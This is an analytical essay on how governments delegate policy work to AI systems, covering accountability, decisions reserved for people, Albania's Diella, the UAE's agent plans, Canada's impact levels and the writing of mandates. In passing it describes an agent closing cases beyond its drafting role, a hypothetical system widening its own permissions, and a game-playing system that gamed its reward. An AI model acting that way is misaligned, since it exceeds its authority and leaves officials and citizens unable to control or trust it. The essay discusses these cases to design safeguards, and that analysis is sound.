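Coglianese and Lehr (2017) make the legal version of the case in *Regulating by Robot*. In their view, American administrative law mainly restricts who sets policy and leaves agencies fairly free to choose their tools. They note that a machine-learning system cannot run until people give it a precise mathematical objective, such as minimising the number of valid claims it refuses. They conclude that an agency keeps its authority if officials choose that objective, and that machine learning can fit within existing law. They also think software avoids the danger in *Carter Coal*, where coal producers regulated their own competitors,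 because an algorithm has no business interests.

This argument suits an agency that trains a model for one task on its own records, but changes in the technology since 2017 have weakened it. A ministry that uses a chatbot today gives instructions to a model that an outside company has trained for general use, and the company's choices still affect the answers. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that AI systems may be biased towards the interests of their providers, so software with no interests of its own may still serve its provider's. Coglianese and Lehr's condition that people must set the objective still looks right, but it is harder to meet than when they wrote.

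### Expertise and the variety of officials

Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency undermines the justification for its own power when it leaves its judgements to software its own staff cannot explain. Legislatures give power to agencies, rather than enacting formulas themselves, because agencies have expert staff who can exercise discretion and adapt to circumstances. An agency that relies on such software no longer supplies that expertise.

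An agency could reply that choosing, testing and supervising a tool is expert work too. A weather service, for example, doesn't give up its expertise by running a computer model. Calo and Citron themselves accept technology that adds to what an agency's staff can do. The reply is good as long as the staff can tell when the tool is wrong, so the dispute is about whether officials can check its output.

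Schmitz and Bryson think officials can nearly always check an AI system's work. They recommend "functional evaluation", in which an official compares a system's inputs with its outputs, without needing to know how the model works inside. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a reader can check both documents to see whether it is right.

Functional evaluation protects an agency against errors of fact more than against poor judgement, though judgement is a large part of what the legislature wanted from its experts. In the invented housing ministry, an official can read a letter and see whether the system filed it under a sensible heading. She can't check in the same way whether one subsidy is better than another, because the file contains no correct answer to compare with the system's, so she has to rely on her own judgement.

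Schmitz and Bryson also worry about the competence of the institution as a whole. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants bring different moral outlooks to their discretionary work and correct one another's blind spots. Some question instructions, and a few blow the whistle. A government that replaces many civil servants with one AI system may lose some of its ability to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones.

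Variety among officials also makes their decisions inconsistent, which is a problem for this argument. The same discretion that lets one clerk notice a cruel result lets another turn away people he dislikes. A sensible compromise would be to apply uniform rules to routine entitlements and keep a mix of people for unusual cases. However, it is hard to know how many people an institution needs before any of them will object to a decision.

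### Who answers for the result

Schmitz and Bryson's main argument is that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, so people must. Bureaucracies keep officials in line by rewarding and punishing them, which works because people reliably care about their jobs, their standing and their liberty. Software has no lasting aversion to penalties, since its operator can delete its memory of a penalty or reprogram its response almost instantly. Schmitz and Bryson reject some philosophers' proposal that modifying or deleting a misbehaving system holds it to account, arguing that this no more makes the system a moral agent than swatting a fly makes the fly one.

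Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for what happens when an organisation treats an AI system as responsible. People credit the system with a responsibility it cannot hold, which hides the fact that nobody holds it. They argue that ethics sinks come from design decisions rather than from the nature of AI, for example when a department buys a system that keeps inadequate records, or gives it a human manner that invites people to trust it as they would a colleague. They would allow AI in a bureaucracy on three conditions. There must be clear and fair lines of human accountability, the people who work with the system must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and it must not impair the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law and keep the state stable over the long term.

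Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, doubt that existing institutions can absorb AI so neatly. They argue that some advanced systems have become centres of power in practice, with effects that nobody can fully trace to any one person. They would treat these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and build checks and balances around them. (They are describing how the systems function and do not claim that software is a person.)

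The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system can have a great deal of authority and still be unable to answer for how it uses it. But the objection exposes a practical weakness in drawing lines of accountability. Naming someone as responsible achieves little if that person could not have changed the result. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this danger and borrow Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A junior official who must answer for 40,000 classifications that she had no time to check is in that position.

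The argument from responsibility doesn't by itself show that any particular decision should stay with people. It requires that someone answer for each decision and have enough control over it to be held responsible fairly. For many decisions, a department could meet that requirement while software does nearly all the work.

### Choices that people must make first

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo extends his comparison with Congress to the question of which decisions people should keep. Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates a "major question", meaning a matter of great significance. He concludes that people might likewise mark some choices as too significant to delegate to AI systems. His examples are the thresholds for critical risks and military use of autonomous AI, which he would leave to people or to AI systems under significant human instruction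 and oversight. An AI system could still do the research and propose a risk threshold, provided that an accountable person could accept or reject it.

However, the legal analogy supports something weaker than a ban. The major questions doctrine lets Congress delegate a momentous choice if it does so explicitly. A similar rule for AI would usefully stop a government from handing over an important choice by accident or through vague drafting, but it would not permanently keep that choice with people.

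Permanently reserving a decision for people requires an argument from legitimacy. The argument is that voters can remove a government whose minister made a bad choice but can't vote out a model. But voters can't remove most civil servants either, and few people think every decision a civil servant makes is illegitimate. The argument therefore seems to require that an elected official understand the choice and adopt it as her own, but not that she do the analysis.

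In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that for many systems, a person's decision to adopt the results at the end comes too late. The results depend mostly on what the designers told the system to optimise, which data they gave it and how they weighed competing aims. A reviewer at the end sees the results but not those choices. Santoro therefore concludes that review cannot restore accountability, and he calls the belief that it can the "oversight fallacy". He argues that governments must set limits before they put a system into use.

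Santoro illustrates this with an invented city that buys a single platform to run its traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budget. Early savings encourage the city to let the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police go where recorded incidents are high, which produces more recorded incidents and appears to confirm the platform's predictions. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but no official can fully explain how the platform traded one aim against another. Residents complain to elected officials, but the priorities were fixed much earlier, at the design stage. A reviewer might have caught an administrative error, such as Santoro's example of a badly calibrated forecast, but could not have supplied the political decision about fairness and efficiency that nobody had made.

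An obvious objection to relying on early limits is that nobody can foresee every trade-off, and that both a system and its surroundings change after launch. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) gives more weight to the powers that agencies need later. It argues that someone should be able to halt or narrow a system without first going through complicated legal and technical reviews, and that records should show who approved the system, with what limits, and who chose to keep relying on it. Santoro can accept most of this, since his own list of limits includes automatic pauses and he thinks that early limits make oversight meaningful. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, ACUS (2024), also supports his doubts about review, warning that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. He goes too far only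 in suggesting that late review can never work. A reviewer who has enough time and can see and change the system's objectives could restore a good deal of accountability, but few reviewers are in that position.

### Four candidates for permanent reservation

A *reserved decision* is one that only a named person may make under the mandate. Some reservations are precautions, which a government can drop once a system has proved reliable. A permanent reservation must be justified even if the system would decide better than the official. Four kinds of decision could plausibly meet that standard.

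The choice of goals has a very strong claim to stay with people, because even Coglianese and Lehr's defence of automation depends on people making it. A system may still suggest goals or point out that two of them conflict. But AI agents have to set smaller goals as they work, and an official who had to approve every one might as well do the job herself. Santoro's city suggests a workable rule that a person should approve any intermediate goal that changes who gains and who loses. Under this rule, the invented housing ministry could let its system choose to read the longest letters first, but not decide that the purpose of the subsidy is to save money.

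*Trading one group's interests against another's* is a closely related decision that should stay with people. Suppose the ministry is comparing two subsidies that cost the same. One would prevent 1,000 evictions, and the other would lower the rent of 9,000 households. The first is better only if preventing one eviction is worth more than nine rent reductions. Although research can show how much an eviction harms a family, it can't settle how much that family should count against nine others who are struggling but will keep their homes. The system can help by calculating the nine-to-one ratio, so that the minister knows exactly what she is deciding.

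Officials cannot make every trade-off of this kind themselves, since even the order of a queue favours somebody. They can decide how much weight each aim gets and let the system apply those weights. Politicians may dislike stating the weights, because a vague aim is sometimes all that a law's supporters agreed on, but a system that ranks options will use some weights whether or not anyone has stated them.

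Coercion includes taking away someone's money, liberty or children, or the care they depend on. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that automated schemes make citizens prove their innocence, which is hardest for people with little time, money or legal help. That is a strong reason to have an official who can listen and change the result. But the bail study is evidence against permanently reserving all coercive decisions for people, and governments already issue many speeding and parking fines with little human judgement.

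A narrower rule would let a system grant, renew or release on its own, but require a named official to decide any refusal, penalty or detention. This rule can also cause harm, because a defendant whom the system wrongly releases may hurt somebody, and money paid in error is not available to the next claimant. On present evidence, people should keep the decision to impose serious coercion. It is much less clear whether they should keep it forever, and the case for requiring a human decision is weak for small fines that an official can quickly refund.

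The remaining candidate is the decision to change the system's own limits, and all the other reservations depend on it. A system that can widen its own permissions could take over decisions reserved for people, including the choice of goals. Greater competence does not solve this problem, since officials would find it harder to notice what a more capable system had changed. Only extensions of the system's powers need to be reserved. A system may usefully narrow its own powers, for instance by stopping when it meets records that it cannot interpret. Stopping can harm people who are waiting for payments, however, so the system should alert an official at once. If a system drafts new permissions for itself and an official signs them without reading them, the system has in effect made the decision, so officials must understand any extension they approve.

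### AI systems with public titles

Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have each given an AI system a role alongside their ministers. In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a "virtual minister" called Diella and said it would manage and award all public tenders. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee it. Diella had started that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the national information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

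Rama's argument was about competence. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports him saying that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins where fair dealing is hard. But the people who build and maintain the technology may have personal ties. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports that prosecutors suspect the heads of the agency that created Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. No court has convicted anyone, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

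Diella has far less power than Rama promised. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that after a year it had no staff or budget, and that its role in tenders was still unclear and under development. Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, which would give people a larger role than having a machine award every contract.

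Diella is not legally a minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the two presidential decrees that mention it, and the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. In its reasons, published on 9 November, the court describes Diella as a platform that helps process procurement data and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), the court held that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official who holds the power. The court also expects institutions to be able to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës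 për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court rejected the opposition's request because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen. The court did not find Diella's appointment constitutional. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) records that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The ruling leaves Diella without formal authority, but it cannot prevent Diella from gaining real authority, which would happen if procurement officials began to sign whatever ranking the system gave them.

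The actress Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million over the government's use of her face and voice for Diella. Ta Nea reports that she had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but not as a minister. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case go ahead.

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. An adviser has no formal authority but may have considerable influence. The cabinet meets in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often ministers follow the system's advice or what they do when they disagree with it.

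The UAE's plan to run half of its government services on AI agents, announced in April 2026, would delegate much more. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who call the plan reckless, quote its promise of AI that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time" without human intervention. They add that the government will judge ministries partly by how fast they adopt it. If "improves" means that an agent may change its own rules while it runs, the plan would delegate the decision on which all the other reservations depend. An agent that can refuse a migrant worker's residence permit also has more power over him than the cabinet's adviser does, though its lack of a title makes it less noticeable.

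## Sorting policy tasks by how much authority they carry

Most government work involves neither coercion nor a choice of goals, and a ministry that put its strictest limits on all of it would gain little from AI. It needs to grade tasks so that the strictest checks apply where a mistake would do the most harm. Some grading schemes are based on what is at stake for the people a task affects and others on how freely the system acts, so the same task can rank near the top of one scale and at the bottom of the other.

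### What makes a task weighty

The obvious factors are how many people a mistake would affect and how severely it would harm each of them. Officials should record these separately, because few people would call a small error in every tenant's rent statement and one wrongful eviction equally serious, even though the two may cost the same in total.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends more on its consequences than on how easily the record can be corrected. A ministry can correct an underpaid housing subsidy in its database within minutes, but the correction comes too late if the tenant has already lost her home.

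Legal effect matters because a refusal changes a person's legal position, while a list of themes from a consultation doesn't. It can be a misleading measure of authority, though, since people can usually appeal against a refusal but not against the list.

Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for value judgement. Two careful clerks who add up the same column should get the same total, but they may well disagree about whether a landlords' association "opposes" a scheme that it wants to amend. The more judgement a task involves, the harder it is to check the system's answer.

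The last factor is how soon somebody would notice an error. Suppose a fault underpays 300 households by £40 a month. Together, the households lose £12,000 if an official notices after one month and £288,000 if it takes two years. Errors in a summary rarely prompt complaints the way missed payments do.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has turned several of these factors into a score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new systems in most federal departments since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments date from 24 June 2025 and followed a fourth review.

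A department begins with a questionnaire. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page dated 28 May 2026. The answers about risk can add up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible.

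Answers about mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal, can earn up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers this to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

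| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Expert reviewers | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may | None required | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may | At least one | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | At least one | The department's deputy head |
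| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The rules on final decisions and approval in this table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A draft of the later amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. For the lower levels, it proposed that people be able to override the system and that an assistant deputy minister approve it. Under the current directive, human involvement still increases with the level.

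The line between Levels II and III therefore matters a great deal, and the deduction for mitigation can move a project across it. That makes sense if the mitigation reduces the risk, but projects also earn points for consulting people about a system, which doesn't make its effects easier to reverse.

Adding up points also allows low scores in one area to offset a grave problem in another. A project with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and fall in Level II. This case is extreme, since real projects with such serious effects would also score points for their data. Still, a ministry designing its own scheme would do better to let any single grave factor set a minimum grade.

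More strangely, a department is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for questions about risk, because a department that hasn't found out how its system affects people can get a lower risk score than one that has.

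Expert review offers some protection. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers must first check the answers and confirm the level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. However, Level I projects need no review, so a project may escape the check if its score is low only because its owners know little about it. Publication helps a little, because departments must post the final assessment online, where outsiders can dispute it.

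The directive covers only *administrative decisions*, meaning those that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that only give an officer a summary, score or recommendation for such a decision, even if the officer makes the final one. It does not cover research, programme evaluation, brainstorming or drafting documents. The guide encourages departments to consider following the directive voluntarily for systems that support policy decisions.

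### The American high-impact category

The United States has one threshold instead of four levels. In April 2025, OMB, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which merged two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into a single "high-impact" one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The memorandum's "principal basis" test covers decisions and actions that have a legal or other significant effect in certain areas, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Those areas include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment (ML Strategies, 2025).

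An agency that puts a use in this category must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* also lists continuing monitoring, human oversight and public accountability as requirements. OMB's memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also requires an agency to have a plan to suspend a high-impact system that performs badly until it complies again. If the agency can't reduce the risk properly, it must give the system up.

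A single threshold is easier to apply and remember than a questionnaire with 106 questions. But none of these duties apply to a use just below the threshold, which gives agencies a reason to argue that a tool is not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies often made that argument when they removed the flag from a use in 2025. Canada's directive avoids this argument because it covers any system that assists a decision at any point.

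### Grading by how freely the system acts

Other schemes, like the OECD's four levels of authority, start with the relationship between the system and its user. Feng and colleagues (2025) also grade the autonomy of AI agents, using five possible user roles.

Autonomy is separate from capability, so buying a more powerful model is no reason to give it more freedom. An official can still direct every step of the work, even when the system could do the whole job alone.

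Canada has a similar scale for agents, separate from its four impact levels. The government's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the scale with the example of scheduling a meeting. An assistive system suggests times, and a person sends the invitations. A semi-autonomous system drafts an invitation for approval, and a highly autonomous system books the meeting and tells the user. At the top of the scale, the system continuously monitors people's calendars, reschedules meetings within set limits and escalates exceptions.

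The meeting is a good example because little depends on it. An agent with the highest autonomy could rearrange meetings all year and do less damage than an assistive system that suggests the wrong cancer drug to a doctor just once. A scale of autonomy describes how much a person will see and control before an action takes effect, but officials still have to judge how bad the result could be.

The Canadian guide combines the two questions in its rule on checkpoints. A person should confirm any action that would send, publish, approve, spend or update records before it happens, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. An agent could therefore move an internal meeting without asking, but would need confirmation to cancel a public hearing. The guide also recommends that departments start with read-only access and add the power to act only for the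 step that needs it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, cites it to support continuous monitoring of such agents and limits on their authority.

Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who advises organisations on adopting AI, proposes a simpler scale for American agencies in a FedScoop opinion article, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. No agency is bound by the proposal. On the first level, advisory AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person remains responsible for acting. On the second, a bounded agent takes reversible actions within a narrow environment. Agents on the third level can, for example, run code in live systems, alter important records, communicate with outsiders without review, or make decisions with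 legal or financial consequences. Tsipursky would require an independent evaluation before an agency grants third-level authority.

He would let agencies use advisory AI widely with ordinary controls on privacy, accuracy and review. That seems right for most office work, but it is too relaxed for policy analysis, where a system with no power to act can still shape a minister's view of 40,000 letters.

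### The Emirates' 70 per cent

The UAE plans to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, and it based this target on a grading of whole services. The cabinet approved a framework for the plan in May 2026. According to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*, Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, later explained that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% had some tolerance for AI, more than the 50% target requires. In the other 30%, he said, the risk of a mistake exceeded what the government would accept, "so we're not even looking at them".

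Al Olama described the method only in outline. Officials assess how much harm an agent's wrong decision could do, and services such as some document renewals can tolerate more autonomy than others. He gave one firm rule, that an agent affecting a person's livelihood is "a red line". The Gulf News account contains no list of the services in each group, scoring rules or description of who did the grading. An outsider can't use it to check whether 70% is cautious or reckless, or whether two officials would have put the same service in the same group.

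The red line would be hard to apply even with a careful mapping, because a single service can fall on both sides of it. Renewing a shopkeeper's trade licence is routine and a mistaken renewal does limited harm, but a refusal may close the shop. If the government grades "licence renewal" as one service, it must either bar agents from thousands of easy cases or let them take away people's livelihoods. Grading renewals and refusals separately would avoid this choice.

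It is also unclear what will count toward the 50%. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought full autonomy in complex areas was much further off. The first agents, which the government launched on 20 May 2026, fit his description of AI-assisted services fairly well. The National reported that the procurement agent would support purchasing teams, the customer-service agent would find information for human staff, and the others would help with tax audits and technical support. A country could reach 50% with tools like these or by letting agents decide cases alone, and the first route would hand over much less authority than the headline figure suggests.

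### The housing ministry's tasks under two schemes

None of the hypothetical housing ministry's four tasks would receive a level under Canada's directive, since none is an administrative decision about a particular client. The American memorandum and Tsipursky's ladder can both be used to sort the tasks, but their results conflict.

| Task | High-impact under M-25-21? | Level on Tsipursky's ladder |
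|---|---|---|
| Sort the 40,000 responses | Probably not, unless the minister relies mainly on the result | 1 if the system only labels letters, 2 if it can also move them, 3 if it can delete them |
| Compare the subsidy options | Arguably yes | 1 |
| Draft the recommendation | Arguably yes, if the minister largely adopts it | 1 |
| Publish the result | Probably not, if the minister has already decided | 3 if nobody reviews the text first |

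The subsidy comparison could be high-impact because it concerns access to housing and may be a principal basis for a decision that affects thousands of households. An agency might reply that the category is meant for decisions about identifiable people, or that the minister will also weigh other advice. The same task is at the bottom of the ladder because the system only reads figures and proposes an answer.

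By contrast, once the minister has chosen a subsidy, posting the announcement doesn't determine anyone's access to housing. But a system that can publish without review is communicating with outsiders on its own, which puts it on the top level of the ladder.

Each scheme catches a danger that the other misses. M-25-21 flags a comparison that could steer the policy even though the system touches nothing outside the ministry, while the ladder flags a login that could put a false announcement in front of every landlord in the country. The ministry should grade each task under both schemes and apply the stricter result, which would leave only the labelling of letters under light controls. Light controls are a little too lenient even for labelling, because it involves judgement and nobody outside the ministry would notice a mistake.

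### Splitting a large decision into small ones

A grading scheme works only if officials apply it to the whole task rather than to each step separately. Suppose the ministry's system groups the letters into themes and drops any theme with fewer than 50 letters. It then proposes criteria for the subsidy based on the remaining themes and scores the options against those criteria. People in shared housing sent only 40 letters, so the system drops their theme, no criterion mentions them, and the option that would have helped them scores badly. Each step looks clerical, and an official who graded the steps one at a time would probably put all of them on the lowest level, even though together they have excluded a group of people from the subsidy.

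The American test is vulnerable to this. If five tools each contribute a fifth of the analysis, an agency can claim that none of them is a principal basis for the decision. Canada's rules are better on this point because they cover a system that makes one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one. They also address systems that grow through small additions. A department must treat an existing system as new if it starts to serve a different population or deliver a different service, but not if it only receives security patches or routine maintenance.

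A ministry should give a step the same grade as the final decision if an error in that step could change the decision without anyone noticing. The 50-letter cut-off could do this, so it should have the same grade as the choice of subsidy unless an official looks at what the system dropped. This rule is more workable than giving every step the grade of the final decision, which would put the spell-checker under the same controls as the comparison of subsidies even though a spelling mistake could not change the decision unnoticed.

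Splitting can also be deliberate. Peterson models a government that builds clear, repeatable checks for its AI systems and then loses power to a successor with worse intentions. Some official actions are plainly allowed, some are plainly forbidden, and many fall in between, but the checks either pass an action or flag it for scrutiny. Since the checks have to be stable to be defensible, an insider can learn what passes and revise a proposal until it does. In the model, once the checks have deterred blatant violations, making them both more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger.

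This is a theoretical result without data behind it, and Peterson does not conclude that governments should give up standard procedures. But the mechanism applies to any published grading scheme, even without an aspiring autocrat. A manager who wants to avoid a slow approval, and who knows that Level II needs no human decision, has a reason to split a project into pieces that each score 50%. One remedy is for auditors to pick finished decisions at random, trace every step that led to them, and grade the whole chain again. Insiders can't predict which decisions will be audited, so they can't plan around the audit as they can around a fixed threshold.

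### Grading the tool instead of the use

The other common mistake is to approve a product once and treat every use of it as approved, when the same software could have uses both inside and outside Canada's directive. Under Canada's guide on scope, a chatbot that directs the public to government websites is outside the directive, but one that officers use to recommend a course of action is inside it. Similarly, summarizing an unclassified news article is outside, but summarizing a client's details to help an officer judge eligibility is inside.

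Departments have an understandable reason to grade tools rather than individual uses. They buy a limited number of products, but staff find new uses every week, too many to review one by one. A department could reasonably approve a product for a list of ordinary uses and require a new grade for any use that affects a decision about a person or a choice between policies. It would have to revisit the list because uses change over time. The Canadian guide on agents warns that teams may gradually start to treat a system's rankings or summaries as decisions, even when they were designed only as support.

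The tool itself also matters, because a harmless use can come with dangerous access. The guide on agents gives the example of a system that was supposed only to draft replies to the public and route their cases. In the department's ticketing software, some of those actions automatically marked a case as closed. During a surge in demand, the agent began closing cases after drafting replies, and some people received incomplete service. An official who graded the use as "drafting" would have described its intended purpose correctly but missed that the agent could close cases.

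Officials should therefore grade the use first, then raise the grade if the system can reach or change more than the use requires. They should grade it again whenever the use or the system's access changes. If the housing ministry later used its letter-sorting system to decide which applications for the subsidy looked urgent, the software would be the same, but a wrong label could now delay a family's help with rent.

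## Writing the mandate

Once officials have graded a task, they have to write a mandate setting out what the system may do. The grade should determine how detailed the mandate is and who signs it. In *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to comparing policy options, HM Treasury asks officials to match the effort they put into a spending proposal to its scale, cost, complexity and risk. The same rule suits mandates. One standing mandate could cover a whole team's use of a chatbot to shorten published reports. The hypothetical housing ministry's comparison of subsidies needs its own mandate, signed by someone senior enough to answer for the choice of subsidy.

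### The clauses

A mandate opens with its purpose. The purpose, like the policy Congress sets for an agency, should be specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a particular action serves it.

The next clause lists the sources the system may use and how recent they must be. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that finds a cheaper itinerary by relying on an out-of-date company policy. The company can't approve the itinerary, even if it is excellent. The clause should also set which source prevails when two conflict, and require the system to treat any instructions in a letter from a member of the public as text to summarise.

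A mandate needs separate lists for outputs and actions, because ordinary verbs don't distinguish between them. Armesto and Kolb note that "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, recording that somebody should send it, or asking for approval. They define an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, which is a good checklist for drafters. For example, "The system may publish the summary" does not specify which version it may publish, on which site, or whether the minister must see it first.

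The clause on reserved decisions applies the earlier arguments about which choices should stay with people. It has to name each reserved choice and the person who makes it. "Value judgements are for the minister" is too vague, because a value judgement may reach the system as one number in a spreadsheet.

Conditions for escalation work best when somebody can observe them. A system can reliably stop when it can't open an attachment, but "stop if the case is unusual" depends on the system's own judgment of what is usual. The clause should also specify who receives the case and what the system does while it waits. In Armesto and Kolb's fuller travel example, the agent may hold a seat on a new flight but must release it if the agent can't get an answer.

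Limits on spending and time cap the computing bill, the number of retries and the length of the run. These limits help even when nobody foresaw what would go wrong. An agent stuck in a loop overnight stops when it reaches its spending limit, whatever caused the loop.

The mandate then names a responsible official. According to *Accountable partial understanding*, no single person has to understand the whole system, but some person or role must accept the evidence, keep the assumptions up to date, approve the delegated authority and respond to challenges. Naming a person is safer than listing a job title because posts fall vacant. The mandate should also name a deputy.

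The last item in the mandate is an expiry date, which keeps a forgotten mandate from staying in force. The mandate lapses on that date unless somebody renews it, and it should lapse earlier after certain events, such as the supplier replacing the model.

### Why no mandate covers everything

Economists call a contract *complete* if it settles what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why real contracts are rarely complete. Drafters can't think of everything, and working out terms for unlikely events can cost more than it is worth. Other terms are useless because no court could verify whether a party had kept them. Even an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas arrive rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

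Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to *reward functions*, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during some kinds of training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. The designers had accurately described what they wanted for the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

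A mandate differs from a reward function because officials write it for a system that somebody else has already trained, but it is incomplete for the same reasons. An official can't anticipate everything that 40,000 people might write, and a term such as "treat all responses fairly" is hard to enforce because nobody can check it. An auditor can check a narrower term, such as "Apply the same labels to a random sample of letters in poor English, and report the error rate."

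People usually get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Nobody has to tell a new civil servant that "remove the duplicates" doesn't mean destroying the only copy of a letter. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers build AI that can fill such gaps as people do. Today's language models have learned from so much human writing that they fill many of them well, and most would probably keep the letter. But an official can't know beforehand which unwritten rules a model will follow, so she should write down any rule whose violation would cause serious harm.

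Some contracts leave gaps on purpose, because the parties expect to learn more and plan to renegotiate. A ministry can do the same when it writes an AI system's mandate. It doesn't know which problems tenants will raise until it reads their responses, so it could at first authorise the system only to sort the responses, then settle the criteria for comparing the subsidies once officials have seen the themes.

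A badly chosen target can also widen the gap between the system's aims and the minister's. For example, if the ministry rewards its supplier for keeping escalations low, the supplier has a reason to tune the system to guess rather than escalate.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb propose a more formal way to define what a system may do without asking. They call the set of such actions a *delegation envelope*. An action belongs to it only if it meets four conditions:

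- **Meaning:** the action does what the person asked for.
- **Evidence:** it rests on sources that the rules allow.
- **Procedure:** it uses a permitted method and permitted tools.
- **Institution:** the system has the authority to take this action in this role.

If *A* is the set of all actions open to the system, the envelope *D* is

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}

The Greek letters stand for the four conditions in the order above, and ∧ means "and". The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

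Software often can't be certain that an action meets the conditions, because it has to interpret ordinary language. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the system may act if

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the confidence it requires, which never falls as severity rises. A system might need far more confidence to make a legal commitment than to reformat a page. Armesto and Kolb give no values for α, so each institution has to choose its own.

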